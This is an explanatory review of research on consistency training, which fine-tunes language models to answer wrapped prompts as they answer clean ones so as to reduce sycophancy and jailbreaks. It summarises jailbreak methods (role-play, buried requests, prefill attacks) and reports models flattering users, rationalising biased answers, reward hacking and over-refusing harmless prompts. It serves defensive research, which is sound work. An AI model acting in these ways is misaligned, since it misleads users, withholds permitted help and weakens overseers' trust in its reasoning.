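# "Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks": the paper by Irpan, Turner, Kurzeja, Elson and Shah and its place in alignment research

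## The problem and the earlier method the paper builds on

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* is a machine-learning paper by Alex Irpan, Alexander Matt Turner, Mark Kurzeja, David K. Elson and Rohin Shah. They did the work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and posted the paper on 31 October 2025. It concerns large language models, which generate text in response to a written prompt and underlie chatbots such as Google's Gemini. These models often respond well to a plain request but badly when the same request comes with a misleading remark. The authors train a model to respond to the request with the remark as it would have responded to the plain request. They took the core of the method from earlier work by Chua and colleagues, who devised it for a somewhat different purpose.

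Irpan and Turner led the project and contributed equally. Elson, the fourth author, also co-wrote *MONA* (2025), which proposes training AI agents on the immediate reward for each action, plus an overseer's approval, so that they do not learn multi-step ways of gaming the reward. He is probably the David K. Elson who finished a doctorate at Columbia University in 2012, with a thesis on modelling narrative, and then joined Google's Speech group.

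### Sycophancy and jailbreaks as one failure

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a model that answers a factual question correctly may switch to a wrong answer if the user says they believe it. Earlier studies that Irpan and colleagues cite found that sycophancy increases with model size and with instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests.

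A jailbreak is text placed around a harmful request to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character, some hide the request in a long list of harmless ones, and some add character strings that a search program found to work. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2024 that safety training mostly shapes the first few words of a response, so a prompt that gets the model past those words can largely avoid the refusal. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (May 2026), Han, Fujimoto and colleagues still described aligned models as often sycophantic and open to jailbreaks.

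The usual remedy for both sycophancy and jailbreaks is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a model on example prompts paired with target responses. For sycophancy, a developer might pair questions in which the user is wrong with correct answers, and for jailbreaks, pair jailbreak prompts with refusals. Somebody has to produce these targets, and stored ones go out of date, which is a major complaint in the 2025 paper.

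Irpan and colleagues argue that sycophancy and jailbreaks have the same structure. In both, the model responds well to a direct request but responds differently when the prompt includes a cue that should have no effect, either a user's opinion or jailbreak text. The request without the cue is the clean prompt, and the request with it is the wrapped prompt. On this view, the model needs to respond to the wrapped prompt as it already does to the clean one, without learning new facts or new rules about what to refuse. Its clean response can therefore serve as the training target. Consistency training is the general name for training a model to behave the same way across related prompts.

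The argument depends on the cue being irrelevant. This is easy to accept for jailbreak text but harder for a user's opinion, since people often mention their beliefs because they want the model to take them into account. The factual multiple-choice questions in the experiments avoid this difficulty because their correct answers don't depend on what the user thinks.

### How bias-augmented consistency training works

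Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a model to respond to a wrapped prompt as it responded to the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues explain it on the Alignment Forum using the sum 2+2 as an example. The following multiple-choice version is close to one in their paper.

1. Take a clean prompt: "What is 2+2? (A) 5 (B) 4".
2. Run the model on it, before any further training, and store the response. Suppose it is "(B)".
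3. Write the wrapped prompt by adding a cue, here a user who says they like answer A and asks what the model thinks.
4. Fine-tune the model to respond "(B)" to the wrapped prompt.

The fine-tuning step uses the ordinary loss for language models. If *y* is the stored response, made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid p_{\text{wrapped}},\, y_{<t})$$

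where *p*_θ is the probability that the model assigns to the next token, given the wrapped prompt and the tokens so far. Suppose the model, swayed by the user, gives "(B)" a probability of only 0.3. Treating "(B)" as one token, the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. Raising the probability to 0.9 brings the loss down to about 0.1. The clean prompt appears nowhere in the formula. It has done its work by supplying *y*.

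The procedure doesn't check that 2+2 is 4. If the model had answered 5 to the clean prompt, 5 would have become the target. BCT therefore needs no answer key, but it can only spread good behaviour that the model already has. Irpan and colleagues use the word "consistency" only when the stored responses come from the model being trained. Training on another model's responses would be plain SFT.

Irpan and colleagues trace consistency training to an earlier method called consistency regularisation, in which researchers train a model to make the same prediction for an unlabelled example and an altered copy of it. In computer vision, the altered copy might be a rotated photograph.

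### What Chua and colleagues wanted, and what they found

In March 2024, Chua and colleagues published the first version of their paper on chain-of-thought reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes out before its final answer. People checking a model would like to treat those steps as an account of how it reached the answer. In the Alignment Forum post *Bias augmented consistency training reduces biased reasoning*, co-author Miles Turpin introduced the work as following earlier research by some of the same people, which showed that this account can mislead. A model may adopt a user's suggestion and then argue for it without mentioning that the user suggested it.

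One of their examples is a question about economic growth whose correct answer is investment tax credits. A misleading prompt pushed the model towards a falling stock of capital goods instead, and the model argued that a falling stock may mean businesses are investing in newer and more efficient technologies. A grader who knows little economics could find that persuasive. Turpin's post therefore argues for consistency, since it may be easier to check whether a model reasons the same way in two contexts than to check whether the reasoning is right.

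Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, a now outdated OpenAI chat model, to resist a single cue, in which the user suggests an answer. They picked the suggested option at random, had GPT-4 write 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, added a version in which the user says what the answer is not, and varied where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. The questions came from three public benchmarks, ARC, OpenbookQA and BIG-Bench Hard. The team used 10,000 training pairs, each with a full chain of thought as its target, and mixed in 10,000 ordinary instruction-following samples to protect the model's general abilities.

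Fine-tuning a model on its own output can change its behaviour regardless of what the prompts contain. The team therefore trained a second model, the self-training control, on self-generated responses paired with clean prompts. Only the difference in behaviour between this control and the BCT model can be attributed to the cues.

They then tested nine biases on question sets that the training had not used. Eight of the biases were also absent from training. Their measure, the biased reasoning rate, is the share of questions on which a model gives the answer the cue favours, minus the share on which GPT-3.5-Turbo gives that answer without the cue. When a user suggested a wrong answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo chose it 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% without the suggestion, so its biased reasoning rate was 23%. For two of the biases, "Are you sure?" and answer position, the measure is how often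 the model changes its answer, on the assumption that an unbiased model never would.

| Bias | What misleads the model | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | The user proposes an answer | 23.0% | 16.5% | 3.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | The user questions a correct answer | 49.5% | 38.6% | 17.0% |
| Post hoc rationalisation | A wrong answer already stands in the model's own part of the chat | 33.2% | 31.5% | 24.5% |
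| Wrong few-shot | A solved example in the prompt has a wrong label | 35.5% | 27.5% | 10.3% |
| Wrong argument | The prompt includes reasoning for a wrong answer | 66.8% | 72.0% | 59.2% |
| Black squares | A square marks the right answer in the examples, then a wrong one | 51.7% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| Hindsight | Examples suggest judging a bet by its outcome | 34.4% | 33.4% | 25.0% |
| Distractor fact | A pointless fact draws attention to one option | 13.5% | 11.7% | 5.7% |
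| Answer position | The order of two texts under comparison | 51.2% | 48.2% | 48.6% |
| Average of the eight untrained biases | | 42.5% | 37.4% | 26.6% |

(The appendix to the 2024 paper appears to print the wrong-argument and distractor-fact rates under each other's names. Read as printed, GPT-3.5-Turbo would have chosen a wrong answer on 79.3% of the distractor-fact questions and the right one on 51.2%, which is impossible. Exchanging the two rows makes the figures fit.)

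On the trained bias, the rate fell from 23% to 3%, a reduction of 86%. On the eight untrained biases, it fell from about 43% to 27% on average, a reduction of 37%. The control achieved roughly a third of the drop in both cases, so these percentages overstate what the cues contributed. The remaining reductions are still substantial, and the spread to untrained biases is the more interesting result. A model trained only to disregard a user's suggestion also became much less likely to follow black squares or to abandon a correct answer under questioning.

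BCT worked less well on two biases. The BCT model was as biased by answer position as the control, and training only modestly reduced the effect of wrong arguments. Chua and colleagues had reasons to expect both results. Answer choices always come in some order, so nobody can write a clean prompt without one, and a remark inserted into a question is a poor model for a cue that is always present. A wrong argument can anchor the model on an option, as a suggestion does, but unlike the other biases, it also supplies reasoning for the model to copy.

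Training the model to ignore opinions and planted patterns did not make its answers less sensitive to a question's wording. The team had GPT-4 rephrase each of 600 questions ten ways and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy, which is zero when every phrasing yields the same answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 1.01 bits before training, while the BCT model and the control both scored 1.10 after it.

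The most telling check of BCT for its original purpose was a manual review. Researchers read 971 chains of thought, without knowing which model had written which, and rated the coherence of the biased ones. Coherent arguments for the biased answer made up 27.2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's output, 21.9% of the control's and 15.1% of the BCT model's. So BCT reduced coherent biased reasoning too, not just clumsy rationalisations that a reader would have caught anyway.

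The side effects were small, with one exception. Accuracy on clean prompts was 61.5%, compared with 61.1% for the control and 62.9% for the original model, and scores on a test of instruction-following held steady. But accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes, because it had been trained to disregard them.

### What the 2025 paper kept and what it changed

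Irpan and colleagues kept the BCT procedure and reused the sycophancy dataset and set-up. They describe one difference in the training pairs, which is that the user always prefers an incorrect answer, whereas Chua and colleagues chose the suggestion at random. Because a random suggestion is sometimes right, it penalises a model that simply learns to contradict the user. If the user is always wrong in training, contradiction would often succeed, and a test in which the user is also always wrong could not show whether the model had learned to contradict the user's view or to ignore it.

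The larger change was to apply the method to jailbreaks, where the clean response is a refusal and the wrapped prompt is designed to undo it. Irpan and colleagues also used newer models, namely Gemini 2.5 Flash and four from Google's open-weight Gemma family. They added a variant, activation consistency training (ACT), which works on a model's internal activations instead of its output. They also gave a new reason for using a model's own responses, which was to avoid stale data. Their example of stale data was the GPT-3.5-Turbo responses that Chua and colleagues had generated fresh for their own experiments. *Two more methods for consistency training and some new ways*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, treats BCT and ACT as part of a wider family of methods.

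The 2025 paper mostly dropped the original aim and no longer measured whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced it. Its sycophancy test counts how often a model picks the user's answer, and the authors switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking mode, which produces reasoning before the answer. Later researchers returned to the question, and *Consistency training while mitigating obfuscation via rate* reports that BCT makes models substantially less likely to mention the cue.

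## The authors' case: respond as if the cue were absent

To protect a model from misleading prompts, a developer normally has to find those prompts and then decide how the model should respond to each. Irpan and colleagues argue that the second task is often unnecessary, because the model's response to the clean prompt already shows how it should respond. In their Alignment Forum post, they suggest that alignment may sometimes be less about saying exactly the right thing than about "saying the same thing across situations".

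Consistency training needs no harmfulness labels and no separate classifier. It also applies to questions the model gets wrong. A model that gives the same wrong answer whatever the user believes is ignorant but not sycophantic. An earlier method by Wei and colleagues relies on questions with known answers and doesn't train the model to be consistent on the ones it gets wrong.

"The same" can refer to what a model writes, which BCT trains, or to its internal state as it reads the prompt, which activation consistency training (ACT) trains.

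### How activation consistency training works

A language model passes each token of a prompt through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. The values after a given layer are the residual stream activations. They depend on the token and the text before it, so a user's remark at the start of a prompt changes the activations on the question that follows.

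Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tried activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small model with about two billion parameters.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the wrapped prompt, overwriting its activations with the stored ones. (Padding gives the two prompts the same length.)
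3. Let the model write its answer with no further patching.

In each test prompt, the user suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice exam question from the MMLU benchmark. The model avoided that answer 49% of the time without patching, 65% with only the twentieth layer patched, and 86% with all layers patched. The authors concluded that matching activations can reduce sycophancy, and that it works better across all layers than at one.

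The 86% is close to the best possible score of about 87%, because a model that ignored the user would still sometimes pick the suggested answer by mistake. Gemma 2 2B answers 61% of unmodified MMLU questions correctly, so if its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it will choose any particular one about 13% of the time.

This test supports ACT less than it appears to. The paper's text describes patching every layer at every position in the prompt, which is close to running the clean prompt, though a figure caption and the Alignment Forum post describe patching only the words that end both prompts. The test could show that the patched state is desirable, but not that training can produce it.

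Nobody can patch a real user's prompt, because there is no clean version to copy from. ACT therefore trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself when it reads the wrapped prompt. The loss is

$$\ell(p_{\text{wrapped}}, p_{\text{clean}} \mid \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - \text{sg}\left(h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\right)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

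Here *p*_wrapped and *p*_clean are the two prompts, θ is the weights being trained, and θ_init is the weights before training. The term *h* is the list of residual stream activations at token position *t* and layer *l*. The squared double bars give the squared distance between two such lists, and 𝔼 averages it over all layers and matching positions. The stop-gradient, sg, holds the clean activations fixed, so training changes only the wrapped ones. If each list held just two numbers, (1, 2) on the clean prompt and (1.5, 1) on the wrapped one, the squared distance would be 0.5² + 1² = 1.25.

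ACT matches activations only in the longest ending that the two prompts share. Suppose a user writes that they like answer A and then asks "What is 2+2? (A) 5 (B) 4". The question is the shared ending, and ACT trains the model to bring the activations on its tokens closer to what they would be without the remark. The remark's tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt. When the authors tried to match activations at all positions, the model's behaviour diverged, and restricting the loss to the shared ending made training more stable.

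When a jailbreak adds text after the request, the restriction limits ACT to a shared ending that contains only the markers that close every prompt, perhaps a single token. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes ACT less effective on such jailbreaks, but report that it still mitigated them.

### The experiments

Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and 27B, Gemma 3 4B and 27B, and the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking mode off. To save memory, they updated only the parameters in the attention blocks, which move information between tokens. They tried several learning rates for each method and kept the run with the best balance of safety and helpfulness on validation data.

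The authors mainly compared their methods with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. The preferred response was the model's own answer to the clean prompt, and the other was its answer to the wrapped prompt. The authors note that DPO in this form is closely related to BCT. They also trained on stored answers from older models.

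For sycophancy, Irpan et al. measured how often a model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user on MMLU questions, and how accurately it answered the same questions without the suggestion.

| Model | No extra training | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
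| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

(Each cell gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's answer, then its MMLU accuracy.)

On the Gemma models, BCT and ACT each raised avoidance by roughly 10 to 15 points, mostly with no loss of accuracy. The gains on Flash were much smaller. BCT raised avoidance from 86.0% to 89.2% and lowered accuracy by about a point. Flash had less room to improve, but its ceiling is about 97% by the same rough calculation as before, so BCT closed less than a third of the gap.

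ACT's gain of 0.7 points on Flash is within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. The paper combines the two measures in a harmonic mean, which rose from 0.881 to 0.892 after BCT but fell to 0.872 after ACT. The abstract's statement that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy equally well fits the Gemma models but not Flash, the one frontier model in the study. DPO was the best method on the smallest model but made Flash considerably more sycophantic.

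### Fewer jailbreaks, more refusals

For jailbreaks, the authors took harmful requests from the public dataset HarmBench and wrapped each in several ways. They kept only cases where the model refused the clean prompt but complied with the wrapped one, leaving 830 to 1,330 training examples per model. They measured the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain a harmful answer, on 1,068 prompts built from ClearHarm and 2,040 from WildguardTest. The test attacks included types absent from training.

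They also tested for over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful, on two small sets of 86 prompts from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded all the responses. When the authors checked a sample of difficult cases by hand, they agreed with 91% of its grades on harmful answers but only 79% on refusals, so the over-refusal figures are less certain.

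| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ClearHarm attacks that succeed | WildguardTest attacks that succeed | XSTest prompts answered | WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT cut the number of successful ClearHarm attacks on Flash from about 724 to 31, but it also made Flash refuse more harmless requests. On WildJailbreak, the share of harmless requests Flash answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%, too large a drop for chance to explain much of it. On XSTest, Flash answered only about ten fewer prompts, and chance could explain much of that difference. DPO gave similar protection, with a larger drop on WildJailbreak and a smaller one on XSTest.

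The WildJailbreak result matters for the authors' thesis because the dataset's harmless requests are written like jailbreaks, and a model that responded as if the wrapper were absent would answer them. The training data may explain why Flash often didn't. The authors kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly, so every BCT target was a refusal. A model can fit such data by ignoring the wrapper or by learning to refuse any wrapped request, and Flash seems to have learned some of both.

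Irpan and colleagues reply that they didn't try to prevent over-refusal because they wanted to compare the methods in isolation. Developers normally add training examples in which the model answers requests that only look harmful, and they expect a suitable mixture to solve the problem. They also note that some BCT runs had a smaller safety gain and lost less helpfulness, but they didn't choose those runs under their selection rule. The reply is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The loss of helpfulness was smaller on the Gemma models. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 76.4% to 11.0%, while the share of prompts answered stayed at 93.0% on XSTest and fell from 97.1% to 89.4% on WildJailbreak.

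ACT showed nearly the opposite pattern. It worked well on the older Gemma 2 models, cutting the success rate of ClearHarm attacks on the 27B version from 71.3% to 13.5%, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded on both Gemma 3 models and on Flash. However, it caused little over-refusal, and both Gemma 3 models answered every WildJailbreak prompt after ACT. The authors speculate that ACT teaches a model to recognise unsafe prompts with few false alarms but many misses. After BCT, Flash tended to refuse outright, while after ACT it explained more and sometimes played the requested character without giving any useful help.

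### Do the two methods change the model in the same way?

BCT and ACT reach similar sycophancy scores, but they evidently change the model in different ways. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B to be less sycophantic. BCT made the activations on clean and wrapped prompts drift further apart, and ACT barely reduced the BCT loss.

Combining BCT and ACT brought no benefit. Averaged over the two attack sets, 5.7% of jailbreaks succeeded on Flash after BCT alone and 6.6% after both. The model answered 75.5% and 75.7% of harmless prompts, respectively. The authors suspect that BCT swamped ACT, whose loss they had multiplied by 0.0001 because even small pushes on activations can change behaviour a great deal. They tried only this one setting, so the result is weak evidence about whether a better balance would help.

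The authors had expected ACT either to be too hard to train or to clearly beat BCT, and they write that they were wrong. They recommend BCT, which is also simpler to run because it doesn't need access to a model's activations.

Irpan and colleagues leave out a control used in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), in which the model is trained on its own responses without any cues. They compare BCT and ACT with the original model, so part of the improvement could come from further training of any kind. A later experiment suggests that this part may be large. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), Gautam, Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on 1,868 ordinary instructions unrelated to sycophancy, and its resistance on a sycophancy test taken from Irpan and colleagues rose from 65% to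 74%. Some of that gain came from the model learning to state its answer in a readable form, a side effect that a control would expose.

### How the activation-level idea has fared since

Gautam and colleagues also compared ACT with BCT on five open-weight models from three developers. They used 4,000 sycophancy prompts to train small add-on weights instead of the models' own weights. The table gives the biased reasoning rate on MMLU, which is how much more often a model picks an answer when the user suggests it.

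| Model | Before training | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.0% | 52.4% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.1% | 41.3% | −0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2% | 18.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 37.8% | 24.2% | −0.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.8% | 24.5% | 1.1% |

ACT almost eliminated the effect of the suggestion, and accuracy without a suggestion changed by no more than a point. This is far better than ACT's result in 2025. BCT's failure is less convincing, because Irpan and colleagues gained about 12 points with it on the same two Gemma models. The training settings may have been too gentle for BCT. If so, the table shows that ACT can work very well, but not that it is the better method.

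ACT's success was also narrow. On a separate test, in which users reveal their views on subjects such as politics and philosophy, the models sided with the user 90% of the time before training and 80% after ACT. A model with no sycophancy would do so 50% of the time.

The study offers no usable evidence on how ACT affects jailbreaks. One appendix table has a note that the team didn't test this, while another lists jailbreak figures for ACT that are identical to those for BCT. BCT didn't reduce the success rate of ClearHarm attacks, which averaged 35% before training and 36% after.

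ACT did badly on two problems that don't fit the pattern of a question with a cue in front. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's own response, and the model carries on from there. These attacks raised compliance with harmful requests by 52 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 36 points on Gemma 3 27B. BCT, with a small amount of training on stored refusals mixed in, reduced both figures to zero. After ACT they were 50 and 80. ACT has nothing to learn from here, because a token's activations depend only on the text before it. The attacker's words come after the prompt, so the prompt's activations are the same with or without them, and the distance that ACT tries to reduce is already zero. (That explains why ACT didn't help, but not why Gemma became worse.)

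The other problem was that Gemma 3 27B tended to write distressed responses when a user kept rejecting its answers. By the twentieth rejection, 62% of its responses to open-ended prompts showed high distress. BCT reduced this to zero, while ACT raised it to 90%. The clean prompt contained only the original question, so most of the long conversation had no clean counterpart for ACT to match. In their LessWrong post, Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend activation-level methods when a wrapper causes the failure and each position has a clean counterpart, and BCT when the failure develops over a whole response or conversation.

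The study supports the 2025 finding that the two methods work differently. Gautam and colleagues invented two relatives of ACT, one matching activity inside each layer's feed-forward block and the other matching attention patterns. All three shifted the activations of Gemma 3 4B in similar directions, while BCT shifted them in a different one. Combining the three with one another gave little or no benefit against sycophancy. Adding the feed-forward method to BCT stopped prefill attacks as completely as BCT alone and kept the model slightly more coherent. The team does not report combining ACT itself with BCT.

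Both methods depend on the model behaving well when the cue is absent. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. They trained open-weight models to misbehave and then applied ACT and BCT, with 20 runs for each combination of method and misbehaviour. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, fell by an average of 55 percentage points with ACT and 49 with BCT. Sycophancy rose by 19 points with ACT and 10 with BCT, although the BCT runs varied so much that the rise could be due to chance. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from the 2025 results to their starting models, which were often sycophantic even on clean prompts.

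## The alternative: train on chosen answers

BCT takes its training targets from the model's own responses to clean prompts. A developer can instead choose the targets, by asking experts to write them, using an answer key or collecting them from another model. People can check these answers before training and reuse them for several models. Chosen answers can also correct mistakes that BCT would train the model to repeat.

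Google DeepMind researchers had already trained models on known answers to reduce sycophancy. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on generated prompts in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the truth, and took the correct answers from benchmark labels. More recently, Google DeepMind researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic chats that display desired traits. The model then did much better on a test of whether it confirms a user's delusions, which is a failure similar to sycophancy.

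### Two ways for answers to go stale

Irpan and colleagues object that stored answers go out of date. Specification staleness occurs when a developer changes the response guidelines after collecting the answers, so training enforces the old policy. Their Alignment Forum post gives the example of a developer who wants a model to be more straightforward, even when it refuses. Stored refusals keep the old tone until somebody regenerates them. BCT would pick up the new tone automatically, because the model's refusals to clean prompts would already have it.

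Capability staleness occurs when training on a weaker model's answers makes a newer model less capable. For example, Irpan et al. trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

They tested only capability staleness. The post describes the ability to keep up with changing guidelines as an advantage "not captured by our experiments". The argument for this advantage is reasonable, but BCT can pass on a new policy only after the model has learned to follow it on clean prompts. The developer still has to provide that training, but doesn't also have to rewrite the sycophancy and jailbreak data.

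### An extreme test and a milder one

For the sycophancy test, Irpan and colleagues reused the GPT-3.5-Turbo answers that Chua and colleagues had collected. Training Flash on them cut its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% after BCT.

Flash also picked the user's wrong answer more often, 18.6% of the time instead of 14.0%. But a less accurate model picks that answer by chance more often. By the same rough calculation as before, chance accounts for about 11 of the 18.6 points after training and 3 of the 14.0 before. If so, training on the stored answers reduced Flash's sycophancy about as much as BCT did, but made Flash less accurate.

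GPT-3.5-Turbo is an extreme choice of source. It is several generations older than Flash and comes from another company, so its answers differ from Flash's in style as well as quality. A developer would more likely reuse answers from its own previous model. The results on the smaller models also suggest that the weakness of the source isn't the whole explanation. Gemma 2 2B, which is unlikely to be more capable than GPT-3.5-Turbo, lost 8 points of accuracy, while Gemma 2 27B lost none. (The stored answers did little for Gemma 2 27B's resistance to sycophancy either, which stayed at about 70%, while BCT raised it to 80%.)

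The training settings may partly explain the poor result. Irpan and colleagues chose the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, by the combined score for resistance and accuracy. The chosen run scored 0.732 on the final test, well below the 0.881 that Flash scored with no extra training. A low enough learning rate would have left Flash almost unchanged, with a score close to 0.881, so their search apparently didn't include one.

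The jailbreak test was closer to normal practice because the stored answers came from the previous generation of models. Gemma 3 was trained on answers from Gemma 2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Model and source of answers | ClearHarm attacks that succeed | WildguardTest attacks that succeed | XSTest prompts answered | WildJailbreak prompts answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
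| Gemma 3 4B, stored | 3.9% | 18.7% | 83.7% | 81.9% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B, BCT | 33.7% | 20.3% | 86.0% | 92.4% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, stored | 6.1% | 17.4% | 83.3% | 69.9% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stored | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% | 85.4% |

On Gemma 3 4B, training on stored answers protected far better against ClearHarm attacks than BCT did. On Flash it protected less well, but the model answered many more of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. On all three models, the method that protected better also caused more over-refusal.

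Models trained on stored answers always scored lower on MMLU than those trained on fresh ones, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points, and the gap on Flash is within the margin of error. Flash had scored 90.3% before any of this training. If both experiments used the same MMLU test, jailbreak training lowered Flash's score by about five points even with fresh answers, far more than the difference between fresh and stored answers.

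Irpan and colleagues call the evidence on capability staleness mixed. They suggest that the previous generation may not have been outdated enough to do harm, and that over-refusal may be a poor measure of capability. They leave open whether the problem lies in a source's benchmark performance, its style or something else.

Some of the extra refusals may come from an older policy, which would make them an example of specification staleness. Before any extra training, Gemma 2 27B answered 74.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while Gemma 3 27B answered 93.0%. Training Gemma 3 27B on Gemma 2's answers lowered its rate to 83.3%, while BCT left it unchanged. That drop amounts to about eight prompts, so this is only weak evidence.

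### Does a model learn better from its own answers?

Other researchers have studied this question in work on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of existing abilities when a model trains on something new. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters on one task and measured the effect on others. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on correct answers written by the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, it improved by 25 points at following instructions but lost an average of 28 points on other tasks. The answers came from a stronger model, so poor answers can't explain the loss.

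On the instruction-following task, training on a model's own correct answers caused less forgetting than training on the larger model's, but forgetting was still severe when the team generated the answers only once, before training. Generating a new set at the start of each pass through the data mostly solved the problem, as did reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for answers it produces during training. Chen and colleagues conclude that training data should be on-policy or close to it, meaning that the current version of the model or a recent one produced it.

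BCT meets this condition only in part. It generates the answers once, although Irpan and colleagues made only a single pass through the data, so the answers had little time to go out of date. The answers are also responses to the clean prompt rather than to the prompt used in training.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that other models' answers are the cause of forgetting. They retested the case where Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting, Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU. With different training settings, SFT on another model's answers matched the gains of reinforcement learning and caused essentially no loss elsewhere. They found that lower learning rates and smaller batches generally gave similar gains with much less forgetting.

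They also compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method. The model writes its own answer, and a copy of the model that can see a stored example guides it. The team chose settings for each method by adding the gain on the new task to the change in older abilities, then tested both on Qwen2.5-7B.

| New task | SFT: gain / loss elsewhere | Self-distillation: gain / loss elsewhere |
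|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Choosing software tools | 28.5 / 2.7 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

(Figures are in percentage points.)

SFT was competitive on the first two tasks and clearly worse on the bar exam. Self-distillation was also less sensitive to settings, which helps when a long search for good ones is impractical. These results make it more plausible that a lower learning rate would have prevented much of the 24-point loss on Flash.

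In work on safety training, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise attributes losses in reasoning ability to safety data that differs from the model's usual output. It has the model rewrite the stored answers in its own style, keeping their content, before training on them. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which answers from outside the model can have a strong training effect but may shift the model away from its normal way of responding.

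The quality of the answers still matters. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) protects a model's earlier skills by mixing in its own answers to old prompts, filtered for quality. The paper credits the benefit mainly to the answers being the model's own, but replaying low-scoring answers worked worse than replaying old training data.

Training a model on its own answers does not automatically make it less sycophantic either. Africa and Mani ran a control that trained models on their own outputs without any consistency method, and sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points, which could be chance.

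This research supports using a model's own answers to limit side effects. It gives less support to the idea that stored answers do harm because they come from a weaker model, since a stronger model's answers can also do harm and careful training can avoid much of that harm.

### Generating new responses throughout training

Han and colleagues, at New York University, make the complaint about stale data against BCT itself. They object that existing consistency training generates its targets once and then trains on them with SFT, which leads the model to memorise the surface forms of the training examples. They argue that such models handle unfamiliar prompts poorly and lose general abilities.

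Their alternative, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), has no stored targets. The model in training, called the student, responds to the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, sees the clean prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's response. For each token, the training signal is

$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid p_{\text{wrapped}}, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y_t \mid p_{\text{clean}}, y_{<t})$$

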